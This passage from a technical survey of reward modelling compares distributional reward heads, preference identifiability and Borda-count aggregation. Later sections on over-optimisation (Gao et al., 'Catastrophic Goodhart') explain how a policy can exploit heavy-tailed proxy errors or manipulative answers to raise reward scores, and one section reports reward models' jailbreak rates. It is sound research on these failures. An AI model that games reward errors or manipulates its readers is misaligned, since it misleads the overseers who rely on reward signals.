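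QRM scores 91.2 on RewardBench. ArmoRM, from *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), predicts a single number for each of the same 19 attributes and scores 90.8. Both use the frozen internals of FsfairX, an 8-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model that scores 83.6 on its own. Most of QRM's gain over FsfairX therefore came with the attribute ratings and weighting, which ArmoRM also has. The 0.4-point difference between QRM and ArmoRM is within the sampling error of a benchmark this size. Dorka suspects that QRM handles conflicting annotations better, but leaves training on raw conflicting labels to future work.

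### How a diffusion head learns to produce ratings

Wang and colleagues, who measured how often HelpSteer2's ratings form separate clusters, built a diffusion reward model (DRM). In diffusion, which many image generators use, a network learns to remove noise from pictures, then makes new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it. DRM applies the same method to ratings. It reuses FsfairX as a frozen encoder and trains only a head of about 12 million parameters.

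1. The encoder turns the prompt and the answer into a vector $h$.
2. The training data supply the answer's ratings $r_0$ on up to 19 attributes, with a mask marking the ones that have a rating.
3. In a fixed share of steps, a generic vector replaces $h$, so that the head also learns what ratings look like in general.
4. The algorithm picks a noise level $t$ and random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, and blends the noise into the ratings:
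$$r_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,r_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$
where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from about 1 to about 0 as $t$ rises.
5. The head sees $r_t$, $t$ and the vector, and predicts $\epsilon$. Training reduces the squared error of this prediction over the rated attributes.

To score an answer, DRM starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps. It does this 32 times in parallel and averages the resulting samples.

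Squared error on ratings leads to the mean, but the diffusion head can still produce two peaks because it predicts an average *given the noisy rating*. For the joke, suppose $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$, which mixes rating and noise equally. A noisy value of 3 almost certainly came from a 4, so the average clean rating behind it is 4.0. A noisy value of 1 probably came from a 0, so the average is 0.24. Near pure noise, all values give an average close to 1.6. A sample therefore drifts towards the middle at first, then moves to one peak or the other as the noise falls.

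A second version, DRM-Pref, is trained on 273,000 comparisons. Comparisons contain no ratings to add noise to, so the developers assign +0.5 to every chosen answer and −0.5 to every rejected one. They also add a Bradley–Terry loss on the denoised scores. If this version produces two peaks, they may reflect only the head's uncertainty about whether an answer was chosen or rejected.

### DRM against models with a single score

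DRM averages 66.2 over six benchmark scores, against 62.3 for ArmoRM and 64.1 for QRM. Wang and colleagues say that the data and backbone are matched, and that the improvement therefore comes from the reward head. The table shows the scores behind each average. PPE, one of the benchmarks, has one part on human preferences and another on questions with checkable answers.

| Benchmark | DRM | ArmoRM | QRM | FsfairX |
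|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench v2 | 65.6 | 66.5 | 70.7 | 62.9 |
| PPE, preferences | 62.5 | 60.6 | 57.2 | 63.1 |
| PPE, correctness | 63.8 | 61.4 | 60.3 | 61.1 |
| RMB | 78.0 | 64.6 | 61.1 | 70.2 |
| RM-Bench | 68.8 | 67.7 | 72.5 | 71.7 |
| JudgeBench | 58.6 | 53.2 | 62.6 | 56.6 |
| Average | 66.2 | 62.3 | 64.1 | 64.3 |
| Average without RMB | 63.9 | 61.9 | 64.7 | 63.1 |

The backbones match for ArmoRM but not for QRM. Dorka's original QRM uses FsfairX, which is built on Llama 3, while the QRM in this table is a later version built on Llama 3.1.

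More than half of DRM's lead over ArmoRM comes from RMB, and without RMB, DRM trails QRM. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tests models on pairs of answers and, separately, on a harder task where the model has to rank the best answer in a list above several others. ArmoRM's RMB score of 64.6 averages both tasks, but DRM's 78.0 covers only pairs, so the two aren't directly comparable. On pairs, ArmoRM gets 78.7 for helpfulness and 66.3 for harmlessness, against DRM's 80.8 and 74.0. Averaged over both tasks, DRM's score is about 70.5, which cuts its lead over ArmoRM on RMB from 13.4 points to about 6 and its overall lead from 3.9 to 2.6.

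ArmoRM's other scores in the DRM table may also be too low. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 69.2 for ArmoRM on RM-Bench and 59.7 on JudgeBench, compared with 67.7 and 53.2 in the DRM table. With the higher scores, DRM's overall lead would be about 1.3 points, although the two JudgeBench results may come from different sets of test pairs.

The rest of DRM's lead over ArmoRM could come from its larger head, which is a three-block transformer, while ArmoRM predicts attributes with a single linear layer. The comparison lacks a control with a head of DRM's size that outputs one score per attribute and trains on the same ratings. The developers also tuned DRM on RewardBench v2, one of the five benchmarks, though it still trails ArmoRM there.

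With its original single-score head, the FsfairX encoder averages 64.3, only 1.9 points behind DRM, and it scores higher than DRM on human preferences and RM-Bench. Two-thirds of that gap again comes from RMB. DRM was also trained on 569,000 extra rated answers. Random variation in sampling does not explain the gap, because DRM averaged 65.9 over ten random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2. Those seeds changed only the sampling, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

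Training data matter much more than any of these heads. An 8-billion-parameter scalar model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* averages 76.9 on the same six columns, and another, built on Llama 3.1, averages 84.0. Both are ordinary Bradley–Terry models trained on 26 million curated comparisons. One stage of that curation removes disagreement from the data by keeping pairs whose label agrees with an existing reward model and having language models judge the rest again.

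URM, whose Gaussian has only one peak, averages 66.1, practically the same as DRM. The similar scores are not very surprising, because these benchmarks mostly test whether a model can pick the better answer and give no credit for reporting that people disagree.

Drawing more samples makes DRM more accurate, raising its RewardBench v2 score from 56.5 with one sample to 65.6 with 32. Wang and colleagues also count this as an advantage, but a single-score model has no sampling noise to average away. DRM is moderately slower, taking 64 milliseconds per answer compared with 39 for FsfairX.

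### DRM's samples against human ratings

A fairer test of a distribution compares it with several people's ratings of the same answer. Wang and colleagues did this with the individual annotations from HelpSteer2, using three measures of distance between DRM's samples and the human ratings, where lower is better. Wasserstein distance is how far, on average, probability has to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Jensen–Shannon divergence and L1 distance compare the probability of each rating separately, so mistaking a 4 for a 3 counts as much as mistaking it for a 0.

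| Prediction | Helpfulness: Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon | L1 | Correctness: Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRM | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| Global prior | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |
| Global Gaussian | 1.032 | 0.254 | 1.054 | 1.024 | 0.252 | 1.052 |
| Single point | 1.032 | 0.254 | 1.407 | 0.995 | 0.415 | 1.386 |

The global prior predicts the same distribution of ratings for every answer. DRM beats it on all three measures for helpfulness. For correctness, DRM beats the prior only on Wasserstein distance, and the prior is better on the other two. A model can improve its Wasserstein distance by putting its ratings in roughly the right part of the scale, which a good prediction of the mean already achieves. The other two measures depend more on giving each rating the right probability, and DRM does this slightly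 worse than the prior for correctness.

The helpfulness results are better than they look, because each answer has only three to five raters and even a perfect model's predictions would differ somewhat from their ratings. For example, if an answer's true distribution were 5% 0s, 20% 1s, 50% 2s, 20% 3s and 5% 4s, a perfect prediction would still have an average L1 distance of 0.83 from the ratings of three raters. DRM's 0.907 is not far above that, although the lowest achievable distance on the real data depends on how those raters vary.

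Next, the team checked whether DRM's samples form several peaks on answers that people disagree about. They counted an output as multimodal if its samples fell into separate regions of the scale.

| Human ratings | Multimodal outputs, helpfulness | Multimodal outputs, correctness |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 point apart | 37.6% | 37.6% |
| At least 2 points apart | 55.5% | 54.7% |
| Both low and high ratings | 63.2% | 62.0% |

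The trend is in the right direction, but DRM also produces several peaks for more than a third of the answers on which raters nearly agree. It is a weak detector of polarised answers. About 24% of answers have both low and high helpfulness ratings, compared with about 34% of the answers for which DRM's output has several peaks. Using several peaks to flag polarised answers would therefore be wrong for roughly two-thirds of the flagged answers.

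Some of the false alarms may be real disagreements that a small panel missed. Others probably come from DRM's training labels. HelpSteer, one of its sources, has one annotator per answer, so DRM, like a mixture head, can learn to predict two peaks when it is uncertain about an answer's quality, even if annotators would agree on it.

The sampling settings may distort the distribution too. When DRM removes noise, it uses guidance, which exaggerates the difference between its prediction for this answer and its prediction for answers in general. A guidance scale of 1 samples from the distribution the head learned. The developers use 7 because it raises the RewardBench v2 score from 57.6 to 65.6. Guidance at scale $\omega$ roughly weights each rating by $p(r\mid x,y)^{\omega}/p(r)^{\omega-1}$. If ratings in general are half low and half high, and the joke's are 60% low, a scale of 7 turns the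 joke's 60–40 split into about 94–6. More denoising steps would normally make the samples more accurate, but going from 10 to 100 steps lowers DRM's score to 49.4. Settings that suit ranking may therefore be poor for measuring disagreement.

Wang and colleagues compared DRM's fit only with very simple baselines, not with QRM, URM or a five-way classifier. The classifier would be the most informative comparison. HelpSteer2 raters choose from only five marks, so a classifier with five probabilities can already represent every possible distribution of a single rating. For this dataset, that weakens Wang and colleagues' argument that diffusion is more flexible because it assumes no particular shape, while heads with fixed categories are limited by the width of their bins. The five-way classifier also did best in Zhang and colleagues' test of which models detect divisive pairs.

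Diffusion has a clearer advantage when raters score several attributes at once. Five attributes with five possible scores each have 3,125 combinations, too many for a simple classifier to learn separately. A diffusion head could in principle learn that the raters who find a joke helpful also find it incoherent. But when DRM ranks answers, it averages its samples and then its 19 attributes into one number, which discards that information.

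## Can comparisons alone show that preferences have several peaks?

Ratings can show a split between raters directly, as when the same joke gets both a 0 and a 4, but comparisons can't. However many raters judge a pair, their labels reduce to a single number, which is how often one answer beats the other.

### One win rate, many explanations

If every rater would score a dull joke B at 2, while 60% would score a blunt joke A at 4 and 40% would score it at 0, then A wins 60% of the time. A would have the same win rate if raters weren't split and both scores followed Gaussians of unit variance, with A's mean just 0.36 higher, since $\Phi(0.36/\sqrt2)\approx 0.6$. However many labels are collected on this pair, they can't show whether A is divisive or just slightly better.

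The win rate doesn't even show which joke has the higher average score. A averages 2.4 and B averages 2. If the people who prefer A scored it 3 instead of 4, A's average would fall to 1.8, below B's, but A would still win 60% of the time.

Changing the loss does not help, because the information is missing from the data. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that a comparison dataset contains no preference information beyond the win rate of each pair. The paper also shows that the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average KL divergence between the true win rates and the model's predictions, weighted by how often each pair appears. With unlimited data, training therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true win rates by this measure. For the two jokes, a margin of 0.41 fits the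 win rate perfectly, so a good fit is not evidence that raters agree.

### When more pairs are enough

A's win rates against other answers provide more information. Suppose every rater would score answer C a 1 and answer D a 3. The divisive A would beat each of B, C and D 60% of the time. If all four scores instead followed unit-variance Gaussians, A would beat C 83% of the time and D about a third of the time. Similar win rates against answers of clearly different quality therefore suggest a split, although a very wide single peak would produce nearly the same win rates over this range.

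Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved a more general result in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*. They consider two groups of raters, each following its own Bradley–Terry model, and a dataset that pools their labels. If the dataset compares at least five answers in every pairing, the win rates almost always determine both groups' scores and the size of each group.

Four answers are too few because they give only 6 win rates for 7 unknowns. In general, $n$ answers give $n(n-1)/2$ win rates. There are $2n-1$ unknowns: the group share and $n-1$ scores for each of the two groups, since each group's scores matter only up to a constant. Five answers give 10 win rates for 9 unknowns.

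One important exception is two groups of equal size with exactly opposite tastes, which produce a 50% win rate on every pair, however strongly they feel and however many answers they compare. The theorem still covers groups that are nearly equal in size and nearly opposite in taste, but their win rates are so close to 50% that telling the groups apart would take an enormous number of labels.

The theorem assumes that each group follows Bradley–Terry and that win rates are known exactly, so it does not account for the data needed to estimate them. Language-model datasets have so few pairs per answer that they rarely come close to these conditions.

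### Rankings and several comparisons from one rater

Linking several judgements to the same person makes the problem much easier. Suppose raters compare two blunt jokes, X and Y, and a mild one, M. Half the raters prefer both blunt jokes to M, and the other half prefer M to both. Each half splits evenly between X and Y. Raters then split 50–50 on every pair, as they would if they all chose at random. Full rankings distinguish the two cases, because divided raters never put M in the middle, while raters who rank at random put it there a third of the time.

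*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021), a robotics paper, made an early case for rankings. In its example, a robot has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The fruit shelf is full, the second is for cooked meals and the third is for toys, so people reasonably disagree about where the banana should go.

They model each group as ranking options by repeated choice. A rater picks a favourite with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, removes it, and chooses again from the rest. Building on earlier theory, they prove that, with unlimited data and except in special cases, rankings of $K$ options are enough to identify $\lfloor (K-2)/2\rfloor!$ groups. Six options are therefore enough for two groups, and eight are enough for six groups. Zhang and colleagues later showed that four options are enough for two groups.

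Myers and colleagues used rankings instead because comparisons fail to identify the groups in some constructed cases. The five-answer theorem allows for such exceptions. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) also object to relying on binary comparisons and argue for ternary preferences.

Several ordinary comparisons from one rater can serve the same purpose as a ranking. If raters are divided over blunt humour, anyone who prefers X to M also prefers Y to M, whereas a rater who picks X over M at random picks Y over M only half the time. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) builds a reward model on this idea.

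Poddar and colleagues' method, VPL, has an encoder that reads several of a rater's comparisons and outputs a distribution over a latent variable $z$, which represents that rater's tastes. The reward model then scores each answer given $z$. Training maximises the likelihood of the rater's labels, minus a KL penalty for moving the distribution over $z$ away from a fixed prior. The only extra data VPL needs is a record of which comparisons came from the same person, which developers have whenever they give annotators questions in batches. Poddar and colleagues report improvements of 10–25% over existing methods on language datasets with diverse users.

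VPL can learn which group a rater belongs to, but not how strongly that group feels. Binary labels do not determine the scale of a reward, so the rewards VPL learns for two users may differ greatly and arbitrarily in scale. Poddar and colleagues rescale these rewards to a common range, which helps when they train a policy for many users. If a developer then averaged the rescaled rewards across users, mild amusement at the joke could count as much as deep offence.

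One person's preferences can also vary with the situation. Myers and colleagues give the example of a timid driver who drives aggressively when in a hurry. An encoder that assumes each person has one set of preferences could infer the wrong ones from such a driver's comparisons on different days.

### Asking the same question twice

A developer can also show the same rater the same pair more than once. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) examines what can be learned from these repeats and from letting raters abstain. A 50–50 split has at least three explanations, which anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish.

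| Explanation | Two raters disagree | Same rater disagrees with herself | Abstains if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's choice varies at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, so all guess | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Disagreement between raters reflects a lasting split only if individual raters tend to repeat their own choices. Let each choice be +1 or −1, and let $\tau$ be the variance, across raters, of each rater's average choice. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the rate at which two different raters disagree, minus the rate at which a rater disagrees with herself, is exactly $\tau/2$. For jokes A and B, two different raters disagree 48% of the time. If each rater always repeats her choice, $\tau$ is 0.96, and if raters also disagree with themselves 48% of the time, $\tau$ is 0.

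Measuring this for individual pairs takes many labels. In the simulations, each pair had 512 ordinary labels, plus up to 64 repeated pairs of labels and 64 labels with an option to abstain. At the same settings, the formal guarantee requires about 9,000 repeated pairs of labels and 36,000 ordinary labels to classify one pair correctly with 95% confidence.

Estimating an average over a whole dataset takes much less repeated labeling, because one repeat on each of many pairs is enough to estimate how much of the disagreement persists when raters are asked again. This assumes that a rater's second answer doesn't depend on her first. If she remembers her choice and repeats it, a random choice will look like a firm preference.

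### Prompt-dependent groups

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, start without any information about the rater and let the prompt stand in for it. Their model is a mixture of $K$ Bradley–Terry models, whose weights depend on the prompt:

$$P(y_1\text{ preferred})=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_k(x,y_1)-r_k(x,y_2))}}.$$

The mixture weights could capture, for instance, that people who ask coding questions usually want short answers. Shen and colleagues justify the mixture with a theorem that a single Bradley–Terry model has an irreducible error when raters fall into groups. A more flexible reward function cannot remove this error, and the minimum loss rises as the groups' preferences move apart.

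But a mixture removes little of this error unless it has information about the rater. Suppose 60% of raters firmly rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% firmly rank them C, B, A. All three pairs then split 60–40. A single Bradley–Terry model can't reproduce this, because if A beats B and B beats C 60% of the time, the model implies that A beats C 69% of the time. The best fit predicts 57% for A over B and for B over C, and 63% for A over C.

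That misfit adds only about 0.002 to the average loss. The remaining 0.673 is unavoidable when predicting a 60–40 split without knowing the rater's group, so a mixture with the correct weights incurs it too. If the model knew the group, the loss would be close to zero.

MiCRo's second stage therefore matters more. In this stage, a router uses extra context, such as the user's instructions or history, and gives more weight to the components that best predict a small number of labelled examples. Shen and colleagues report that the full system matches fully supervised methods.

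The groups in their data were criteria rather than people. For HelpSteer2, they created a separate preference label for each attribute, such as helpfulness or verbosity, dropped the pairs on which all attributes agreed, and pooled the remaining 23,500 examples. Their results therefore show more about separating criteria than about separating groups of raters.

### Anchors for a learned variance

A Gaussian head like URM's can also learn from comparisons. If it predicts a mean $r$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each answer, then

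$$P(y_1\text{ preferred})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right).$$

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all these probabilities unchanged. A learned standard deviation of 2 therefore can't be interpreted by itself.

Their solution is to add two anchor labels, which record whether an answer's quality reaches a low threshold $t_1$ and a high threshold $t_2$. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities of reaching them, and let $z_k=\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$. Then

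$$s=\frac{t_2-t_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=t_1+s\,z_1.$$

Suppose the thresholds are 1 and 3, and an answer reaches the lower one 84% of the time and the upper one 50% of the time. Then $z_1=1$ and $z_2=0$, so its mean is 3 and its standard deviation is 2.

This works only if the scores follow a Gaussian. For joke A, 60% of raters are above the low threshold and the same 60% are above the high one. The two $z$ values are then equal, so the formula divides by zero and the best-fitting Gaussian is infinitely wide. The anchor labels still show the split, with 40% of raters in the low band, none in the middle and 60% in the high band. A model with a separate probability for each band could represent this. OPRM's labels of good, normal and bad give the same kind of information.

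Fang and colleagues generated their anchors from the scores of external reward models or language-model judges. Each answer gets a single value from such a score, which can set the scale but can't show how people differ. The information about human disagreement comes from the comparisons, where they train on the fraction of annotators who chose each answer. They report better reward modelling than other methods on four datasets with diverging preferences.

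### Pooled comparisons follow the Borda count

Most developers collect none of this extra information and fit one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's comparisons. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what such a model learns. It uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the criterion she is applying.

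In their example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which benefits most users slightly and harms low-income students badly.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if the data compare all pairs of answers equally often, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average win rate against the others. The slope of the loss is zero at its minimum. Without a penalty on large scores, this means that the sum of an answer's predicted win rates equals the sum of its actual win rates, so an answer that wins more often overall has a higher score. Adding the penalty doesn't change the ranking.

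Three answers from one of their proofs show how this can differ from average utility. The last column gives the fitted Bradley–Terry scores, with c set to 0.

| Answer | Raters' scores | Average | Borda count | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 from 60%, 0 from 40% | 6 | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| b | 3 from 90%, 1 from 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| c | 2 from everyone | 2 | 0.33 | 0 |

Answer a has by far the highest average rating, and it beats each of the others 60% of the time. But b beats c 90% of the time, so the fitted model ranks b first and predicts that b will beat a more often than not. A model trained with squared error on ratings would learn the averages and rank a first. When some answers are divisive, the choice between collecting ratings and comparisons can therefore change which answer ranks first.

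The Borda count in effect replaces each rater's score with its rank among the available answers, so a 10 counts the same as any other first-place score. This limits the influence of a few people with extreme views, but it also gives less weight to the students who badly need the grant. Whether ranks or scores are better depends on whose preferences should count.

The ranking also depends on which answers the developer includes. Without c, a beats b 60–40 and comes first. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds the same kind of dependence in DPO, even with unlimited data. It also describes a survey question about buying an electric car for which the Borda count and the average reward rank the options differently.

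Borda counts and averages agree when hidden context spreads every answer's scores around their mean in the same way, but they can differ when some answers are more divisive than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm using only comparisons can fix this in general. Their example is much like joke A, whose admirers might score it 3 or 4 without changing any comparison.

This result is consistent with the theorem about five answers because the two assume different raters. Raters in this proof always choose the answer they score higher, so the strength of their preference doesn't affect the data. Raters who follow Bradley–Terry choose more consistently when their preference is stronger, so their consistency reveals its strength.

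### Hidden context and jailbreaks

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose an alternative, distributional preference learning (DPL), which predicts a distribution of scores for each answer but still trains on comparisons. One version uses the Gaussian model above. The other works like OPRM but uses ten evenly spaced scores and counts ties as half a win.

They tested DPL on Anthropic's HH dataset, where raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A model could guess the criterion from the prompt, since the harmlessness prompts were mostly attempts to elicit bad behaviour. They therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion, so that the prompt no longer revealed which criterion was used.

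They then trained reward models from Llama-2 7B and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response, and the jailbreak rate is how often a model scored the harmful one higher. The risk-averse versions rank responses by the 1% quantile of the predicted distribution instead of its mean.

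| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Bradley–Terry | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Bradley–Terry | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Gaussian DPL | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Gaussian DPL, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten-score DPL | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten-score DPL, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

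Both DPL models preferred harmful responses more often than plain Bradley–Terry when they ranked answers by the mean, so predicting a distribution did not help by itself. The benefit came from ranking by the low quantile, which penalises an answer that does well on one criterion and badly on the other. With 187 pairs, the fall from 25.1% to 13.4% is probably real, but the fall to 20.3% could be chance. Both risk-averse models were also about two points less accurate on helpfulness than plain Bradley–Terry.

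The distributions did detect the mixture of criteria. The team measured the share of the variation in scores that the answer explained. In the Gaussian version, this share was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for both together. Because the share is a ratio, the unknown scale of the scores cancels out.

None of this shows that the distributions had two peaks. The Gaussian version can have only one, and the developers trained the ten-score version with a bonus for spreading its probabilities, so some of its spread comes from the bonus. The low quantile needs only more spread on contested answers to work, even if there is a single peak. This quantile suits harmful requests, where one strong objection should be decisive, but it would also penalize every joke that some people dislike. The developers did not train a policy on any of these scores, so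 the jailbreak rates measure only how the reward models judged responses that other chatbots had already written.

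## Why do the tails of reward error matter once a policy is optimised?

A policy in training shifts towards answers that the reward model scores highly, including ones it overrates. The score is $U=V+X$, where $V$ is an answer's true value and $X$ is the reward model's error. The policy's gain in true value depends on how rare large errors are and whether they fall on good or bad answers.

### A reward model in place of human raters

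Measuring over-optimisation directly is expensive, because every point on the curve needs many fresh human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

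The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ the rate at which they erode. Under best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and falls to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL.

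The KL of best-of-n is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 nats (the unit of KL when logarithms are natural) for $n=1{,}000$ and 10.0 for $n=60{,}000$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, then used it to successfully predict the results at $n=60{,}000$. But neither formula comes from a theory, and the one for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at the start, which they say is probably wrong.

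Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A policy five times as large gained less from optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same KL.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so the same KL can reflect different amounts of optimisation in the two methods. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, although they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

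The gold model's labels in this experiment contained no errors or inconsistencies, so there was no rater disagreement for a heavy-tailed or multimodal noise model to explain. The proxies still misdirected the policy, because they were smaller than the gold model and were trained on a limited sample of its labels.

### How far more comparisons help

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the KL budget and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of true rewards, then no policy can gain more than

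$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term limits how far the policy may move, and the second limits how much the comparisons can tell it about where to go. A KL budget much above $\log(pM)$ therefore buys nothing except a higher risk of over-optimisation.

Adding data helps slowly because of the logarithm. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by 40%, and raising it another 40% would take about 60 billion comparisons.

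The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, against 99.0% for $\log M$ and 80.3% for $\sqrt M$. This rules out growth as fast as $\sqrt M$ but barely separates $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. With noisy labels, these two fitted the smallest proxy about equally well. For the larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ was more clearly the better fit when the labels were clean.

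The theory explains why true reward plateaus, but not why it falls. The proof that a policy can come close to the limit uses a proxy equal to the average true reward given all the comparisons, and optimising that proxy harder never lowers the expected true reward. Real proxies are evidently worse than this one. The theory also assumes that true rewards are Gaussian. The experiments covered best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, and used no reinforcement learning or human labels.

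### A large reward for almost no KL

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what a KL penalty can guarantee when the proxy reward has errors. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, some policy can reach any average proxy reward, however high, while its KL divergence from the starting model stays arbitrarily close to zero.

Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $t^{-2}$, for $t$ of 1 or more. The starting model then produces errors above one million with probability $10^{-12}$. Now build a policy that copies the starting model 99.9% of the time and otherwise draws one of those extreme answers, in their original proportions. With this tail, the average error above one million is two million, so the policy's average score rises by about 2,000. Its KL is

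$$0.001\,\log\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}}+0.999\,\log\frac{0.999}{1-10^{-12}}\approx 0.0207-0.0010\approx 0.02\text{ nats}.$$

Best-of-2 costs 0.19 nats, about ten times as much.

The next table varies the threshold and adjusts the share of outputs to keep the gain constant. The last column does the same for an exponential tail, where the chance of an error above $t$ is $e^{-t}$ and the gain is about 1,000 in each row.

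| Errors above | Share of outputs moved there | KL with tail $t^{-2}$ | KL with tail $e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 1.5 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 0.17 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 1,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.0022 | 1,000 |

If the reward errors are heavy-tailed, the KL divergence needed for a given gain in reward falls towards zero as the errors get larger. With an exponential tail, it stays at about one nat per unit of reward at every threshold.

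The difference comes from the logarithm in the KL. Moving probability to a rare output increases the KL roughly in proportion to the logarithm of how rare that output was. An error of size $t$ has a log-rarity of $t$ under the exponential tail, so the KL and the reward grow together. Under the power law, the log-rarity is only $2\log t$, so the KL grows ever more slowly than the reward. Spreading the change over many outputs reduces the KL a little under the exponential tail, but a gain of $g$ still requires at least $g-\log(1+g)$ nats. A KL limit of 0.02 nats therefore allows a gain of at most 0.21.

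The theorem applies to language models because a model builds its answer by appending tokens, and the reward depends only on the finished text. Any reweighting of whole answers therefore corresponds to some policy.

If true value is light-tailed, a policy with a tiny KL divergence from the starting model cannot shift the average true value far in either direction. For a Gaussian true value, 0.02 nats allows a shift of at most 0.2 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues call the outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", although the policy ends up no better than the starting model and is not necessarily harmful. The failure would be hard to spot, since 999 in every 1,000 answers look like the starting model's.

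The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and KL would both grow during training, in which case true value might grow too. A model with a limited input length also has a highest possible score, so its errors cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. If the largest error is 30, moving 0.1% of outputs there adds only 0.03 to the average error, which is negligible. The result matters for reward models that can give extreme scores, which is one reason to worry about a link function that stretches the margins of lopsided pairs.

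### Light tails without independence

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks.

Similar results have been proved for a simpler kind of optimisation, which keeps only answers that score above a threshold. The table gives the average true value of answers with a particular score when true value is a standard Gaussian. It compares an independent Gaussian error of the same size with an independent error whose tail is $t^{-2}$.

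| Score | Gaussian error | Error with tail $t^{-2}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

When the error is Gaussian, true value rises by half a point on average for each extra point of score. A score of 100 under the heavy-tailed error almost certainly comes from a huge error on an ordinary answer, so selecting more strongly for high scores brings average true value back to where it started.

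The reassuring result's weakest assumption is that reward error is independent of an answer's quality, like random noise added to the score. A reward model is likely to make its largest errors on answers unlike its training data, and those answers differ in quality from the rest. An elaborate plan, for example, is harder to judge than a simple one and can also do more good or more harm. When an answer is written to manipulate its reader, the manipulation both makes the answer bad and raises its score.

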